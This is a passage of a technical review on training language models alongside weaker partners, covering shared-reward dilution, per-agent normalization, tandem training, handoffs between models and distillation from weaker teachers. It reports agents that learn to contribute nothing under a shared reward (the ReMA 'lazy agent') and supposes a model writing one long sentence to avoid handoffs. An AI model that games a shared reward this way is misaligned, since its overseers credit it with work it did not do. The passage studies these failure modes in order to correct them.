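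One remedy for relative overgeneralization is to make the learner more optimistic. Zhu and colleagues propose judging an action by the best of several possible next states instead of the average. Their method often beat the alternatives in simulated cooperative tasks. In the matrix game, the same idea would value A at +3 and B at 0, so the agent would keep trying A. But optimism only makes sense if the partner can improve. With a partner stuck at 30%, an agent that keeps choosing A loses 3.3 points per game, compared with 1.8 for B.

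### When one model stops contributing

The dilution works differently if either model can do the whole job alone. With the same success rates of 90% and 50%, a team that needs only one correct result succeeds 95% of the time. Each model's learning signal is scaled by the probability that the other fails, so by 0.5 for the stronger model and 0.1 for the weaker one. The weaker model gets the full reward most of the time, whatever it does. We might therefore expect it to stop contributing and leave the task to the stronger one.

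The most detailed study of this behaviour uses two equally capable agents, so it does not test that prediction. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, in which a meta-thinking agent plans and monitors the work while a reasoning agent carries out the steps. The agents take turns, and the reward depends on the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often returned blank text or just summarized what the meta-thinking agent had written. Zhang, Li and colleagues call this a lazy agent.

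To measure each agent's contribution, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one step so that it could not use that text when writing the next step. They computed the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the block. A divergence near zero means the step made almost no difference. Before training, both agents influenced the predictions substantially. During training with ReMA, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's influence grew. Accuracy on a 500-problem MATH test fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. A prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

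A step can influence what comes next without being useful, since it may be wrong. Here, though, the blank replies support the same conclusion as the measurement.

Both agents used the same weights and differed only in their instructions, so the laziness came from the role and the training method, not from a weaker model. Zhang, Li and colleagues trace it to a step that divides the training signal from each attempt by its number of turns. If two attempts earn the same reward, one in two turns and the other in six, each turn of the shorter attempt gets three times the weight. Attempts with a lazy agent had fewer turns early in training, so training reinforced the successful ones more strongly.

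They argue that the same step also penalizes short failures less. Their formula implies the opposite, because it gives short failures more weight per turn too. The bias towards short attempts should therefore come from the successes.

Their remedy removes the division and adds a reward for influence, averaged over similar steps in different attempts. It also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, and gives it a separate reward when this helps. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, ReMA averaged 52.0% on seven mathematics benchmarks, the same model trained alone with GRPO averaged 55.1%, and the corrected system averaged 58.4%. On a set of olympiad problems, the corrected system scored 52.3%, which fell to 47.9% with the division kept and 45.3% without the reward for influence.

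In another system, the team stopped using one of its members. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a team that answers questions by searching for information. A verifier calls a search agent if the team needs more evidence, or an agent that writes the answer if it has enough. Standard GRPO compares every agent's rewards with the average and standard deviation of the whole group of attempts, even though some agents take part in only a few.

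Suppose the team makes 20 attempts at a question and 19 succeed. It called the search agent in two of them, one successful and one not. The group's average is 0.95 and its standard deviation about 0.22, so the search agent gets an advantage of +0.23 for the success and −4.36 for the failure. If the software normalized the search agent's rewards separately, the advantages would be +1 and −1. Feng and colleagues show that the mean squared size of an agent's gradient grows roughly in proportion to

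(σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²) / σ²

where μ and σ are the group's average and standard deviation, and μ_k and σ_k are those of the attempts in which agent k took part. In this example, the factor is about 9.5. Normalizing each agent's rewards separately brings it down to 1.

With three separately trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, standard GRPO produced a team that never called its search agent. The team averaged 28.0% on seven question-answering benchmarks, while a single model trained with GRPO reached 42.1%. Per-agent normalization raised the team's score to 43.8%. Most of the improvement came from using each agent's own standard deviation, which alone gave 42.9%, while using only each agent's own average gave 39.1%.

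All three copies started equal, so a weak partner wasn't the cause here either. But a partner that the team calls mainly when an attempt is going badly would have rewards far from the group's average and especially unstable updates.

### How the stronger model did in mixed teams

In *Interactive Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2025) report how well the stronger of two language models works alone after the two train together, which few experiments on unequal models do. In their method, ILR, each model solves a problem, analyses its partner's solution and then writes a new answer. They trained pairs of models on MATH problems and tested each model alone on five mathematics benchmarks. They also trained the same pairs with MAPoRL, in which models discuss a problem over several turns. MAPoRL uses PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older method that GRPO simplifies.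 The table shows the stronger model's average solo accuracy in percent, over five random seeds.

| Stronger model | Weaker partner (starting score) | Start | PPO alone | GRPO alone | MAPoRL pair | ILR pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B (34.0) | 54.7 | 56.4 | 56.2 | 57.5 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-7B (50.8) | 54.7 | 56.4 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B (34.0) | 50.8 | 52.3 | 52.3 | 53.3 | 54.1 |

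The stronger model improved more with a partner than alone in every pair. The size of the capability gap made little difference. With ILR, the 14-billion-parameter model's final score was only 0.2 points lower when its partner started almost 21 points behind than when its partner started 4 points behind. It also did better outside mathematics, scoring 52.5% and 53.9% on a set of general-knowledge questions after training with the two partners, compared with 50.0% after training alone with GRPO.

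However, ILR gives each model its own reward rather than a shared team reward. A reward model scores each model's answer, and the software adds a term for how far that score is above or below the partner's average. A weak partner therefore tends to raise the stronger model's reward. ILR also protects the stronger model from bad advice during training. If a model revises a correct first answer into a wrong one, the software, which has the solutions, trains on the first answer. The paired models also wrote more text per problem than a model training alone, so some of the gain may come from extra compute. The results show that a much weaker partner need not hold a model back when each model has its own reward, but they provide little evidence about fully shared rewards.

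MAPoRL is somewhat closer to a shared reward. A reward model scores every answer in the discussion. In one version, a model's reward for an answer also depends on what both models write later. For two models, two turns and no discounting of later scores, the reward for a first answer is

½ × its own score + ¼ × own next score + ¼ × partner's next score

A weaker partner thus controls only a quarter of the reward, which limits the dilution.

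Park and colleagues paired Microsoft's 3.4-billion-parameter Phi-3 with either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3-8B. The Llama model was the largest of the three but the weakest on its own. The trained pairs did better than untrained ones, but Park and colleagues report only joint scores.

They did test solo accuracy after training identical copies of Phi-3 together. On GSM8K's grade-school math problems, it was 60.9% before training and 60.4% or 61.1% afterwards, depending on which turn of the discussion the model was trained for. On a test of logical inference from text, it went from 45.1% to 45.8% or 45.3%. The models had become better at discussion without getting noticeably better or worse alone. But this experiment trained only the later turns, so it probably wasn't a hard test of whether joint training harms solo accuracy.

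Two newer studies also mixed models of different sizes. Feng and colleagues kept a 7-billion-parameter model as the verifier in their search team and replaced the other two agents with 3-billion-parameter Llama models. The mixed team did about as well as a team of only 7-billion-parameter models, at 41.8% lower cost. Feng and colleagues did not report whether the verifier's solo score changed.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of models in which a Thinker writes some reasoning and a Solver uses it to produce the answer. Before training, a pair combining the 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 averaged 44.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 58.1% for OLMo3 in both roles. After training with a shared reward, the mixed pair averaged 58.0% and the OLMo3 pair 60.1%,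 so training removed most of the disadvantage of including the small model. Without solo scores, we can't tell whether the small model had improved or the large one had learned to make up for it.

### Giving each model its own credit

Researchers disagree about how much individual credit matters. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system that trains every agent on one collective advantage, without separating their contributions. It cites earlier work on the video game StarCraft, where agents trained only on a team reward performed as well as agents trained with estimates of individual credit. Those agents shared their parameters, so none of them was a less capable model, and the results are limited evidence about unequal partners.

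Li and colleagues estimate individual credit by asking what would have happened without one of the agents. In their Thinker and Solver pairs, the Solver also answers the question without any help, and

Thinker's credit = team's reward − Solver's reward alone

If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker gets +1 when it turns a wrong answer into a correct one, −1 when it does the reverse, and 0 when it makes no difference. A shared reward would instead credit it for every problem the Solver could have solved anyway. The Solver's solo reward acts as a baseline, and it doesn't bias the Thinker's updates because it doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote.

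Counterfactual credit had a small measured benefit over a shared reward. On a 500-problem MATH test, it scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher for four models trained with GRPO. Results elsewhere were mixed, and one model fell from 57.5% to 45.0% on a short competition test. The pair of OLMo3 and the small Qwen model averaged 60.4% over five benchmarks with counterfactual credit and 58.0% with a shared reward. Most of that difference comes from about four problems on two short tests. Li and colleagues ran each experiment once, and the counterfactual runs also used more compute.

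This kind of counterfactual credit doesn't help with dilution. If the task needs both models, removing either one gives a reward of zero, so the credit equals the team's reward. In that case, it is better to keep the partner's output fixed while the stronger model makes several attempts at its own part. If the partner succeeds half the time, half of these groups of attempts provide no signal because every attempt fails. In the other half, the stronger model's rewards are as informative as in solo training. Overall, it needs about twice as many attempts as it would alone, instead of 11 times as many. This is easiest when the partner acts first, since the software can reuse the partner's output.

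Another option is to freeze one of the models. *Avalon-M1* notes that several systems, including Moonshot's Kimi, train only the planner and leave the workers' weights unchanged. Kimi K2.5 can coordinate up to 100 sub-agents (Zhang, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*). With frozen workers, the planner no longer has to adapt to partners that change during training. But the workers still fail as often as before, and their failures still dilute the planner's reward signal. The planner may also learn to work around weaknesses that the next version of the workers won't have.

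If the stronger model is frozen while the weaker one trains, its solo score cannot fall, and the weaker model learns from the shared reward almost as efficiently as it would alone. If the weaker model's success rate rises from 50% to 80% while the stronger model's stays at 90%, the team's success rate rises from 45% to 72%. Detecting an improvement in the stronger model then takes 3.5 times as many attempts as it would in solo training, down from 11 times. The stronger model learns nothing while frozen, but joint training slows its learning much less when it resumes.

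## Taking turns with a weaker model inside one answer

Two models can also share a reward by taking turns writing a single answer. The stronger model then has to work around its partner's mistakes, and its reasoning helps the pair only if the partner can continue from it.

In tandem training, developers deliberately pair a stronger model with a weaker one so that the stronger model learns to reason in a way that less capable models, and perhaps people, can follow. The weaker model's weights stay frozen, and the stronger model works alone after training. Prover-verifier games have a similar aim, but there the weaker model grades the solution instead of helping to write it.

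### Strong players and good teammates

The idea comes from a chess study, *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024), which used two existing programs. Leela is a superhuman engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, and Maia imitates human players, in this case those at about the 20th percentile on the website Lichess. In one of the study's games, each side has a strong and a weak player. A coin flip before every move decides which of the two makes it, and they can't consult each other. An excellent move by Leela can therefore lose the game if it leads to a position that Maia can't handle.

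Hamade and colleagues built three engines to replace Leela on one of the teams. The first uses only Maia to guide its search. The second simulates the next two turns for every combination of players who might make them. The third is a copy of Leela trained further on games between mixed teams. The table gives each engine's percentage of the points, counting a draw as half a win.

| Engine | With Maia, against Leela and Maia | Alone, against Leela |
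|---|---|---|
| Search with Maia's judgement | 56.5 | 0.5 |
| Simulation of the next two turns | 66.5 | 14.0 |
| Leela trained on mixed-team games | 55.0 | 12.5 |
| A second Maia | 7.5 | 0.0 |

All three engines beat Leela when each side had a weak partner but lost badly to it when playing alone, so winning alone and winning with a weak partner are different skills. A team of two Maias scored only 7.5%, so being weak isn't enough to make a good teammate. The simulating engine's moves lowered its winning probability by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its partner's moves lowered it by only 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for those of Leela's partner.

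Some of this advantage came from setting traps for the opposing team's weak player. A version of the simulating engine that looked only for traps scored 62.5%, and one that tried only to help its own partner scored 57.0%. The engine with further training, the closest of the three to tandem training for language models, showed no immediate benefit to its partner's next move. A mathematics problem has no opposing team to trap, so the chess scores are only a rough guide to what a language model could gain by helping its partner.

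The same engine learned from both Leela's moves and Maia's. When Hamade and colleagues left out Maia's moves, its solo score against Leela rose from about 13% to 36.5%, but its team score fell from 55% to 52%. The second version also trained on more games, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, imitating the weaker player seems to have caused much of the loss in solo strength and made the engine a somewhat better teammate.

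### How two models write one text

West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, adapted the method to text. One training attempt works as follows:

1. Both models receive the problem, and a coin flip decides which one starts.
2. Both models read the text so far and propose a next token. The software keeps the active model's proposal.
3. Whenever a new word is about to begin, another coin flip decides which model writes it.
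4. Once the text is complete, a program checks the final answer and gives the whole text one reward.
5. The software updates the stronger model only.

The size of a turn matters because the stronger model can learn to avoid handoffs. If control could change only at the end of a sentence, the stronger model would do better by writing very long sentences, since that keeps the weaker partner from making mistakes. Training would reinforce this, and the model could end up writing the entire solution as one sentence without becoming any easier to follow.

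Word boundaries are harder to avoid. If a fair coin is flipped at each one, a model has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping control for the next ten words. It can still keep control throughout a long formula, which may contain no spaces. A later version of tandem training therefore also flips the coin after 32 tokens without a word boundary.

The other important choice is what to do with the partner's tokens. The partner's probabilities don't depend on the stronger model's weights, so only the stronger model's own tokens appear in the gradient of the joint score:

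∇ E[reward] = E[reward × Σ ∇ log π(token)], summed over the tokens the stronger model wrote

Masking means leaving the partner's tokens out of the update. The stronger model then trains only on tokens it wrote, so the update needs no importance ratio, and this avoids the main difficulty with pooled attempts. The partner still influences training through the text it writes around those tokens and through the reward.

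Without masking, the stronger model also learns to imitate its weaker partner's words, but only from successful attempts. West and colleagues did not mask the partner's tokens in their main experiments, so their stronger model could have changed its style because it learned that some habits make the pair fail, or because it copied its partner.

### Grade-school mathematics with Llama-2

West and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, using two versions of Meta's Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters. The stronger model, a specialist with extra training on GSM8K's practice problems, solved 39% of the test problems. Its partner, the general chat version, solved 24%. The specialist had also learned from the dataset to repeat each calculation between double angle brackets. The chat model doesn't use this notation, so the researchers could easily use the notation to measure whether the specialist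 was adapting.

Within 20 updates, the share of the specialist's answers containing the brackets fell from 99% to 0%, and its solo accuracy fell to 33%. Its accuracy later settled around 30%, an overall decline of about nine points, though still above the partner's level.

As a control, West and colleagues trained the specialist in the same way on text it wrote alone. It kept using the brackets in 99% of its answers, so the partner was responsible for the change in notation. But accuracy fell here too, from 40% to 34%. They conclude that the training method caused this loss, not the partner. They trained the specialist only on correct attempts, which they suspect shifted training towards easier problems.

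The specialist lost about nine points of accuracy with the partner and six in the control without it. Accuracy can therefore fall without a partner, but the partner may still have done some harm. With 1,319 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive.

The partner could also make the suspected problem worse. If training keeps only correct attempts, each problem's weight is proportional to how often it is solved. Suppose the specialist alone solves an easy problem 80% of the time and a hard one 20%. The easy problem then gets four times as much weight as the hard one. If the pair solves them 60% and 5% of the time, the easy problem gets 12 times as much.

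The explanation itself may also be wrong. When a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, discarding failures is the same as using the basic policy gradient with a baseline of zero. On a model's own text, that gradient still points towards higher average accuracy on the training problems, even though easy problems count for more. The control's loss may therefore have come from noisy updates, with only two attempts per problem, or from further training on problems the specialist had already seen. This argument doesn't cover unmasked text from a partner, where the update also trains the model to imitate the partner, so the two runs may have lost similar amounts for different reasons.

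West and colleagues also prompted the partner in other languages, and this experiment gives the best evidence that the method is not solely to blame. With a partner prompted in French, the specialist switched from English to French, and its solo accuracy settled between 22% and 24%, a loss of at least 15 points and far more than in the control. The specialist had adapted to its partner, as intended, but Llama-2 is probably worse at mathematics in French than in English.

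A better training method prevented much of the damage. West and colleagues gave failed attempts a negative weight, so that the specialist learned from them too, and reduced the weight of the partner's tokens. With the English-speaking partner, accuracy stayed around 40%, but the brackets still disappeared. With the French-speaking partner, accuracy stayed above 30% but below its starting level.

A stronger model can become easier for a partner to follow without losing accuracy, at least when both write in English. But West and colleagues report solo accuracy only for settings that combine ignoring failures with copying the partner, so either change, or both, could have caused the loss. Testing each change separately and measuring solo accuracy would help identify the cause.

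### Training with GRPO and a masked partner

A 2026 version of tandem training removes both problems. It uses GRPO, which learns from failures as well as successes, and it masks all the partner's tokens. The stronger model starts as Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct and trains on about 40,000 competition problems. Its partner is a frozen copy of the same starting model, so a capability gap appears only as the stronger model improves.

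The results use a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model makes n attempts and c of them are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two correct attempts out of eight, pass@1 is 25% but pass@4 is 79%. A high pass@4 therefore shows that a model can find the answer, but not that it does so reliably.

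In the handoff test, the trained model and the original one take turns writing reasoning steps, switching at every paragraph break. Handoff robustness is the joint score divided by the trained model's solo score. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Training | Solo pass@4 | Joint pass@4 | Handoff robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone, 200 steps | 55.6 | 52.4 | 94.3 |
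| GRPO alone, 120 steps | 53.1 | 50.6 | 95.2 |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty | 50.2 | 49.2 | 98.0 |
| Tandem training, 120 steps | 54.9 | 54.7 | 99.8 |

Tandem training almost eliminated the loss in performance from handoffs. The tandem-trained model's joint score was 2.3 points higher than that of the best model trained alone, and a problem-by-problem comparison on three of the benchmarks suggests that the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Turns were a few words long in training and whole steps in the test, so what the model learned wasn't limited to one turn length. The advantage was smaller when a coin flip decided which model wrote each step, instead of strict alternation (58.1% to 56.5% on pass@8).

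After tandem training, the stronger model's solo score was 0.7 points below that of ordinary GRPO. With standard errors of about two points, this gap isn't evidence of harm, but it doesn't rule out that the model missed a small gain. Tandem training also took longer to reach the selected checkpoint, 9.4 hours compared with 7.8.

The KL penalty in the third row discouraged the model from moving away from its original probabilities. The model's robustness of 98.0% is high mainly because its solo score was low. Forcing the stronger model to resemble its partner token by token lowered its solo performance by about five points, a drop that writing with the partner did not cause.

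The frozen partner predicted the tandem-trained model's reasoning only slightly better than the GRPO model's. The partner's cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability) it assigned to each token, was 0.129 on the GRPO model's text and 0.118 on the tandem-trained model's. These values correspond to typical per-token probabilities of about 88% and 89%.

Most of the difference came at the beginning of steps that depend on earlier text, such as "So L=3 works." Cross-entropy there was about 0.07 lower after tandem training, but it was almost the same for self-contained steps. The GRPO model used more headings and bold labels, while the tandem-trained model used more phrases that connect one step to the next.

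Some of the gap in predictability may reflect shorter training. After 120 steps, the GRPO model's text had a cross-entropy of only 0.114, slightly lower than the tandem-trained model's, though the GRPO model scored worse. Predictability also doesn't show that a weaker model understands the text, since it may find a familiar phrase easy to predict without being able to tell whether the argument is correct.

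### Larger gaps and unfamiliar partners

The main limitation of this experiment is the choice of partner. The stronger model was paired with an earlier version of itself, so the two had the same vocabulary and similar habits, and only one training run separated them in skill. Even without tandem training, the pair scored 94.3% of what the stronger model scored alone. The results are therefore limited evidence about partners that are far weaker or were trained by another company.

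The chess experiments suggest that style could be a serious obstacle. Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with Stockfish, a chess engine of a different design, weakened to Maia's level. Two engines built to work with Maia scored only 44% when both teams used this new partner, so they were now worse teammates than plain Leela. Training for one weak partner may even make a model worse at working with another of equal skill.

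A proper test would vary the capability gap and the model family separately, using a much weaker partner from the same family and partners of several skill levels from another family. It would check whether the stronger model got worse or improved less than it could have, and then test it with partners it did not train with. If the models use different tokenizers, the software also has to pass plain text between them and switch only at points where both can continue.

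A very weak partner might make word-by-word training impractical. Suppose the partner takes 50 turns in each attempt. If it has a 2% chance of making a fatal mistake on each turn, about 36% of attempts avoid one. If the chance is 10%, only 0.5% do, and a group of eight attempts contains a success just 4% of the time. GRPO would then get no training signal from most problems. Giving the partner fewer turns at first would help, but it would also reduce the pressure on the stronger model to write for that partner.

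In a related experiment, *Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a frozen 3-billion-parameter partner. The larger model wrote a solution, which was cut off at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through, and the partner finished it. The larger model received ten times as much reward for a correct finish by the partner as for a correct answer of its own.

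This method improved the larger model's solo accuracy compared with ordinary training on verifiable rewards, from 76.2% to 77.0% on a 500-problem MATH test, from 89.4% to 92.0% on GSM8K and from 11.6% to 14.8% on the 2024 AIME. The method has only one handoff, so the larger model never has to recover from the partner's mistakes. Both models also came from the same family, and the partner's attempts required extra compute.

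Tests without joint training cover larger differences between models. In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut off solutions by Google's Gemma-3-4B and had other models finish them. Gemma-3-4B solved 68.1% of problems alone. The table gives accuracy in percent. The cut points are shares of the solution's total log-probability, so they don't correspond exactly to shares of its length.

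| Model that finishes | Alone | After 25% of Gemma-3-4B's solution | After 50% | After 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 36.3 | 41.8 | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8 | 43.6 | 53.2 | 63.8 |

Handing over halfway lowered the score by 15 to 18 points compared with letting the stronger model finish, a much larger loss than in the Qwen3 experiment. Lu and colleagues argue that handoffs work better within a model family, but their results don't establish this, because the Llama model was also better at mathematics than the smaller Gemma. The Llama model scored below its own solo level after the earliest handoff, which fits their argument. But it also scored below that level, at 42.2%, when it continued from the same early point in a solution by the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

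Other evidence suggests that a large gap in ability doesn't always make reasoning hard to continue. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models partial solutions from 12 reasoning models, using only solutions that reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to be somewhat less helpful to the small ones, with a rank correlation of −0.39. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy but came 11th in helpfulness. However, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, third in accuracy, was the most helpful.

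The two small models came from different companies, Microsoft and Meta, but their rankings of the 12 models agreed closely. Solutions that help one weak model may therefore help others too. This would benefit tandem training if it also holds when a model trains with only one partner, though the chess result with Stockfish is a reason for caution.

A stronger model also has to cope with whatever its partner writes, and a high solo score doesn't guarantee that it can. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, inserted reasoning about an unrelated question into solutions that models would otherwise have got right. AM-Thinking-32B had the best mathematics score of the 15 models, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time. A partner's mistakes would usually be on topic, so they may be harder to notice than the inserted text,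 but they may also distract the model less from the question. Tandem training at least gives a model practice in continuing from text it didn't write.

Developers can also train the weaker model to work with a frozen stronger one. In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to alternate stretches of reasoning with a frozen copy of itself, then replaced the copy with a stronger model. The stronger model could come from another model family because the two communicate through text. The small model may still steer the stronger one into a wrong answer, but this could only cause a team loss because the stronger model's weights don't change.

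## Imitating a weaker teacher

In the tandem experiment with Qwen3, a penalty for moving away from the partner's probabilities lowered the stronger model's score by about five points. Distillation can go further by making the partner's probabilities the entire training target.

### Where the loss has its minimum

Suppose the answer to a question depends on one token. The student gives the right token a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3, while the teacher gives each 0.5. In on-policy distillation, the right token's advantage is log(0.5/0.7) = −0.34 and the wrong one's is log(0.5/0.3) = +0.51. Updates therefore make the right token less likely until both models give it 0.5, when both advantages are zero.

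In general, both directions of the KL divergence have their minimum at the teacher's own distribution:

arg min over π of KL(π‖π_teacher) = π_teacher

The student therefore learns to reproduce the teacher's errors as well as its knowledge. *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the teacher's performance as a theoretical ceiling on plain on-policy distillation. In practice, a student can end slightly above its teacher or well below it, because training usually stops before the two models match and the loss covers only the prompts used in training.

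The clearest test with a teacher that really was weaker comes from *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). The student, JustRL-1.5B, was made by training DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning. The teacher was R1-Distill-1.5B itself, so the student learned to imitate its own earlier, weaker version. The loss was the reverse KL divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher), computed on the student's own text over its 16 most likely tokens at each position. On three sets of competition problems, the student's performance fell almost exactly to its level before reinforcement learning.

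*Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports a similar experiment that used only the beginnings of the student's solutions. The student still fell towards its teacher's level, even though the teacher never scored a final answer.

The stronger model, acting as the student, got worse in both experiments. When models pool their attempts, much of the damage seems to come from training on text the learner would rarely write. That can't explain the decline here, because the student wrote all the text itself, and in the first experiment the teacher was its direct ancestor. Training the student to imitate a weaker teacher was enough to undo its earlier training.

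### Giving the teacher less weight

Many distillation methods keep a second source of information in the loss. In pretraining, where a model learns to predict ordinary text, the usual mixture is

loss = (1 − α) × prediction loss on the text + α × KL(teacher‖student)

With α = 0, the teacher has no influence, and with α = 1, the student learns only from the teacher. For a given context, the student's best probabilities are then a weighted average:

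π = (1 − α) × true frequencies + α × teacher's probabilities

Suppose one token is always correct and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.5. At α = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the student gives that token a probability of 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. A student that starts at 0.7 can therefore still improve a good deal, even though its teacher is worse.

Developers can also combine a verifiable reward with a KL penalty of strength β. The best policy then multiplies the teacher's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for the right answer, a teacher probability of 0.5 becomes 0.88. But a teacher probability of 0.01 becomes only 0.07, so the student can still do badly on questions the teacher rarely gets right.

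Another option is to stop imitating the teacher early. An untrained student is worse than even a poor teacher, so it can learn from that teacher until it catches up. *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning* (2026) finds that moderately weaker teachers speed up the early training of image models, while teachers that are too weak sometimes slow it down. Its method switches distillation off once the student has passed the teacher. But if the student starts out ahead, stopping early mostly just limits the damage.

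Researchers found uses for weak teachers well before trying them on language models. In deep mutual learning, introduced for image classifiers in 2018, several networks train at the same time, each on the correct labels and on the others' predictions. Even a large network could benefit from training with a much smaller one. Co-distillation, from the same year, applies a similar idea to copies of a model that train in parallel on different machines. In 2020, Yuan and colleagues reported that a poorly trained teacher, far less accurate than its student, could still improve the student.

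The usual explanation is that the teacher acts as a regularizer, keeping the student from fitting its training data too closely. A teacher that gives some probability to several categories helps keep the student from becoming overconfident, even if the teacher often ranks them wrongly. This works because the student's loss still includes the correct labels.

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) tested whether the same is true of language models in pretraining. They trained 24 teachers, with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 10 to 300 billion tokens of text. Each then taught a 1.7-billion-parameter student, which trained on 50 billion tokens. The table shows the percentage change in the student's results compared with ordinary pretraining, where a positive change is an improvement. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so it improves when it falls.

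| Teacher | Teacher's weight | Perplexity, same kind of text | Perplexity, other text | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B, 10B tokens | full | −68.7 | −146.5 | −8.6 |
| 0.7B, 10B tokens | best partial | −2.9 | −3.2 | −0.5 |
| 0.7B, 50B tokens | full | −21.8 | −28.5 | −3.3 |
| 0.7B, 50B tokens | best partial | −0.3 | +1.6 | +0.7 |
| 1.7B, 50B tokens | full | −5.9 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| 1.7B, 50B tokens | best partial | +1.0 | +3.5 | +1.5 |

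At full weight, all three teachers made the student worse, including the one that matched it in size and training. At partial weight, most of the harm disappeared, and the two better teachers helped on unfamiliar text. The best weight for the small teachers in the table was 0.2, the lowest that Lu and Liu tried.

The gains from weak teachers are small, however, and some may be luck, because Lu and Liu tried six weights and reported the best one for each type of evaluation. Two of their 3.8-billion-parameter models that differed only in random seed scored 42.9% and 42.2% on the benchmarks, a relative difference of 1.7%, which is larger than the benchmark gain from any teacher in the table. Perplexity on other text varied much less between seeds, so the perplexity improvements are more convincing.

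A weak teacher could also do more harm to a stronger student. When an 8-billion-parameter student learned from the 0.7-billion-parameter teacher, with both trained on 50 billion tokens, its perplexity on familiar text was 3.2% worse than without a teacher. Its perplexity on other text was still 1.4% better, and its benchmark accuracy was almost unchanged.

### Transferring only the difference

A weak model may have learned something useful even if its overall behaviour is a bad target. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, try to isolate the useful part by comparing two weak models, one better than the other. Their method, W2S-OPD, adds the difference between these two models to the student's original probabilities and uses the result as the target.

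The calculation uses logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each token. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With z for logits, the target is

π_target = softmax(z_student + α × (z_better − z_worse))

Here z_student comes from a frozen copy of the student from before training, and α sets how strongly the difference counts. The same formula in terms of probabilities is

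π_target ∝ π_student × (π_better / π_worse)^α

Suppose there are three possible tokens, of which A is right, and α is 1:

| Token | Student | Better weak model | Worse weak model | Better / worse | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

Training the student to match the better weak model would lower its probability for A from 0.50 to 0.40. Using the difference between the two weak models instead raises it to 0.73, because the better one is twice as likely as the worse one to choose A. Both weak models overrate C equally, so that error cancels out.

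An error that only the better weak model makes doesn't cancel out. If that model had learned to prefer B, the target would move towards B too. The student's target is still fixed, so its performance still has a ceiling, but the ceiling is no longer the level of the weak models. Raising α makes the target more ambitious, but Yu and colleagues found that performance fell on most benchmarks when α was too large. The method also needs models with the same vocabulary, since it subtracts logits token by token.

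Yu and colleagues used Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning turned off as the student, and built the target from smaller Qwen3 models in three ways. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Pair of sources | Scores of the sources | Student before | Plain matching to the better source | W2S-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B after and before reinforcement learning | 48.8 and 14.9 | 17.0 | 46.5 | 51.8 |
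| Ordinary 4B and 0.6B | 14.9 and 1.7 | 17.0 | not tested | 23.0 |
| 4B with a correct and a wrong hint | 14.9 without hints | 17.0 | not tested | 18.4 |

The teacher in the first row, a 4-billion-parameter expert, is smaller than the student but stronger on this task, where it starts 31.8 points ahead. Plain matching brought the student to within about two points of the teacher, as the ceiling argument would suggest. W2S-OPD brought the student three points above the teacher, but each training step took about 20% longer.

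With plain matching, the student did surpass the teacher on a task outside the training data. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 38.9% to 54.4% after it trained only on mathematics, while the teacher scored 51.8%. The student presumably combined the teacher's way of reasoning with its own broader knowledge.

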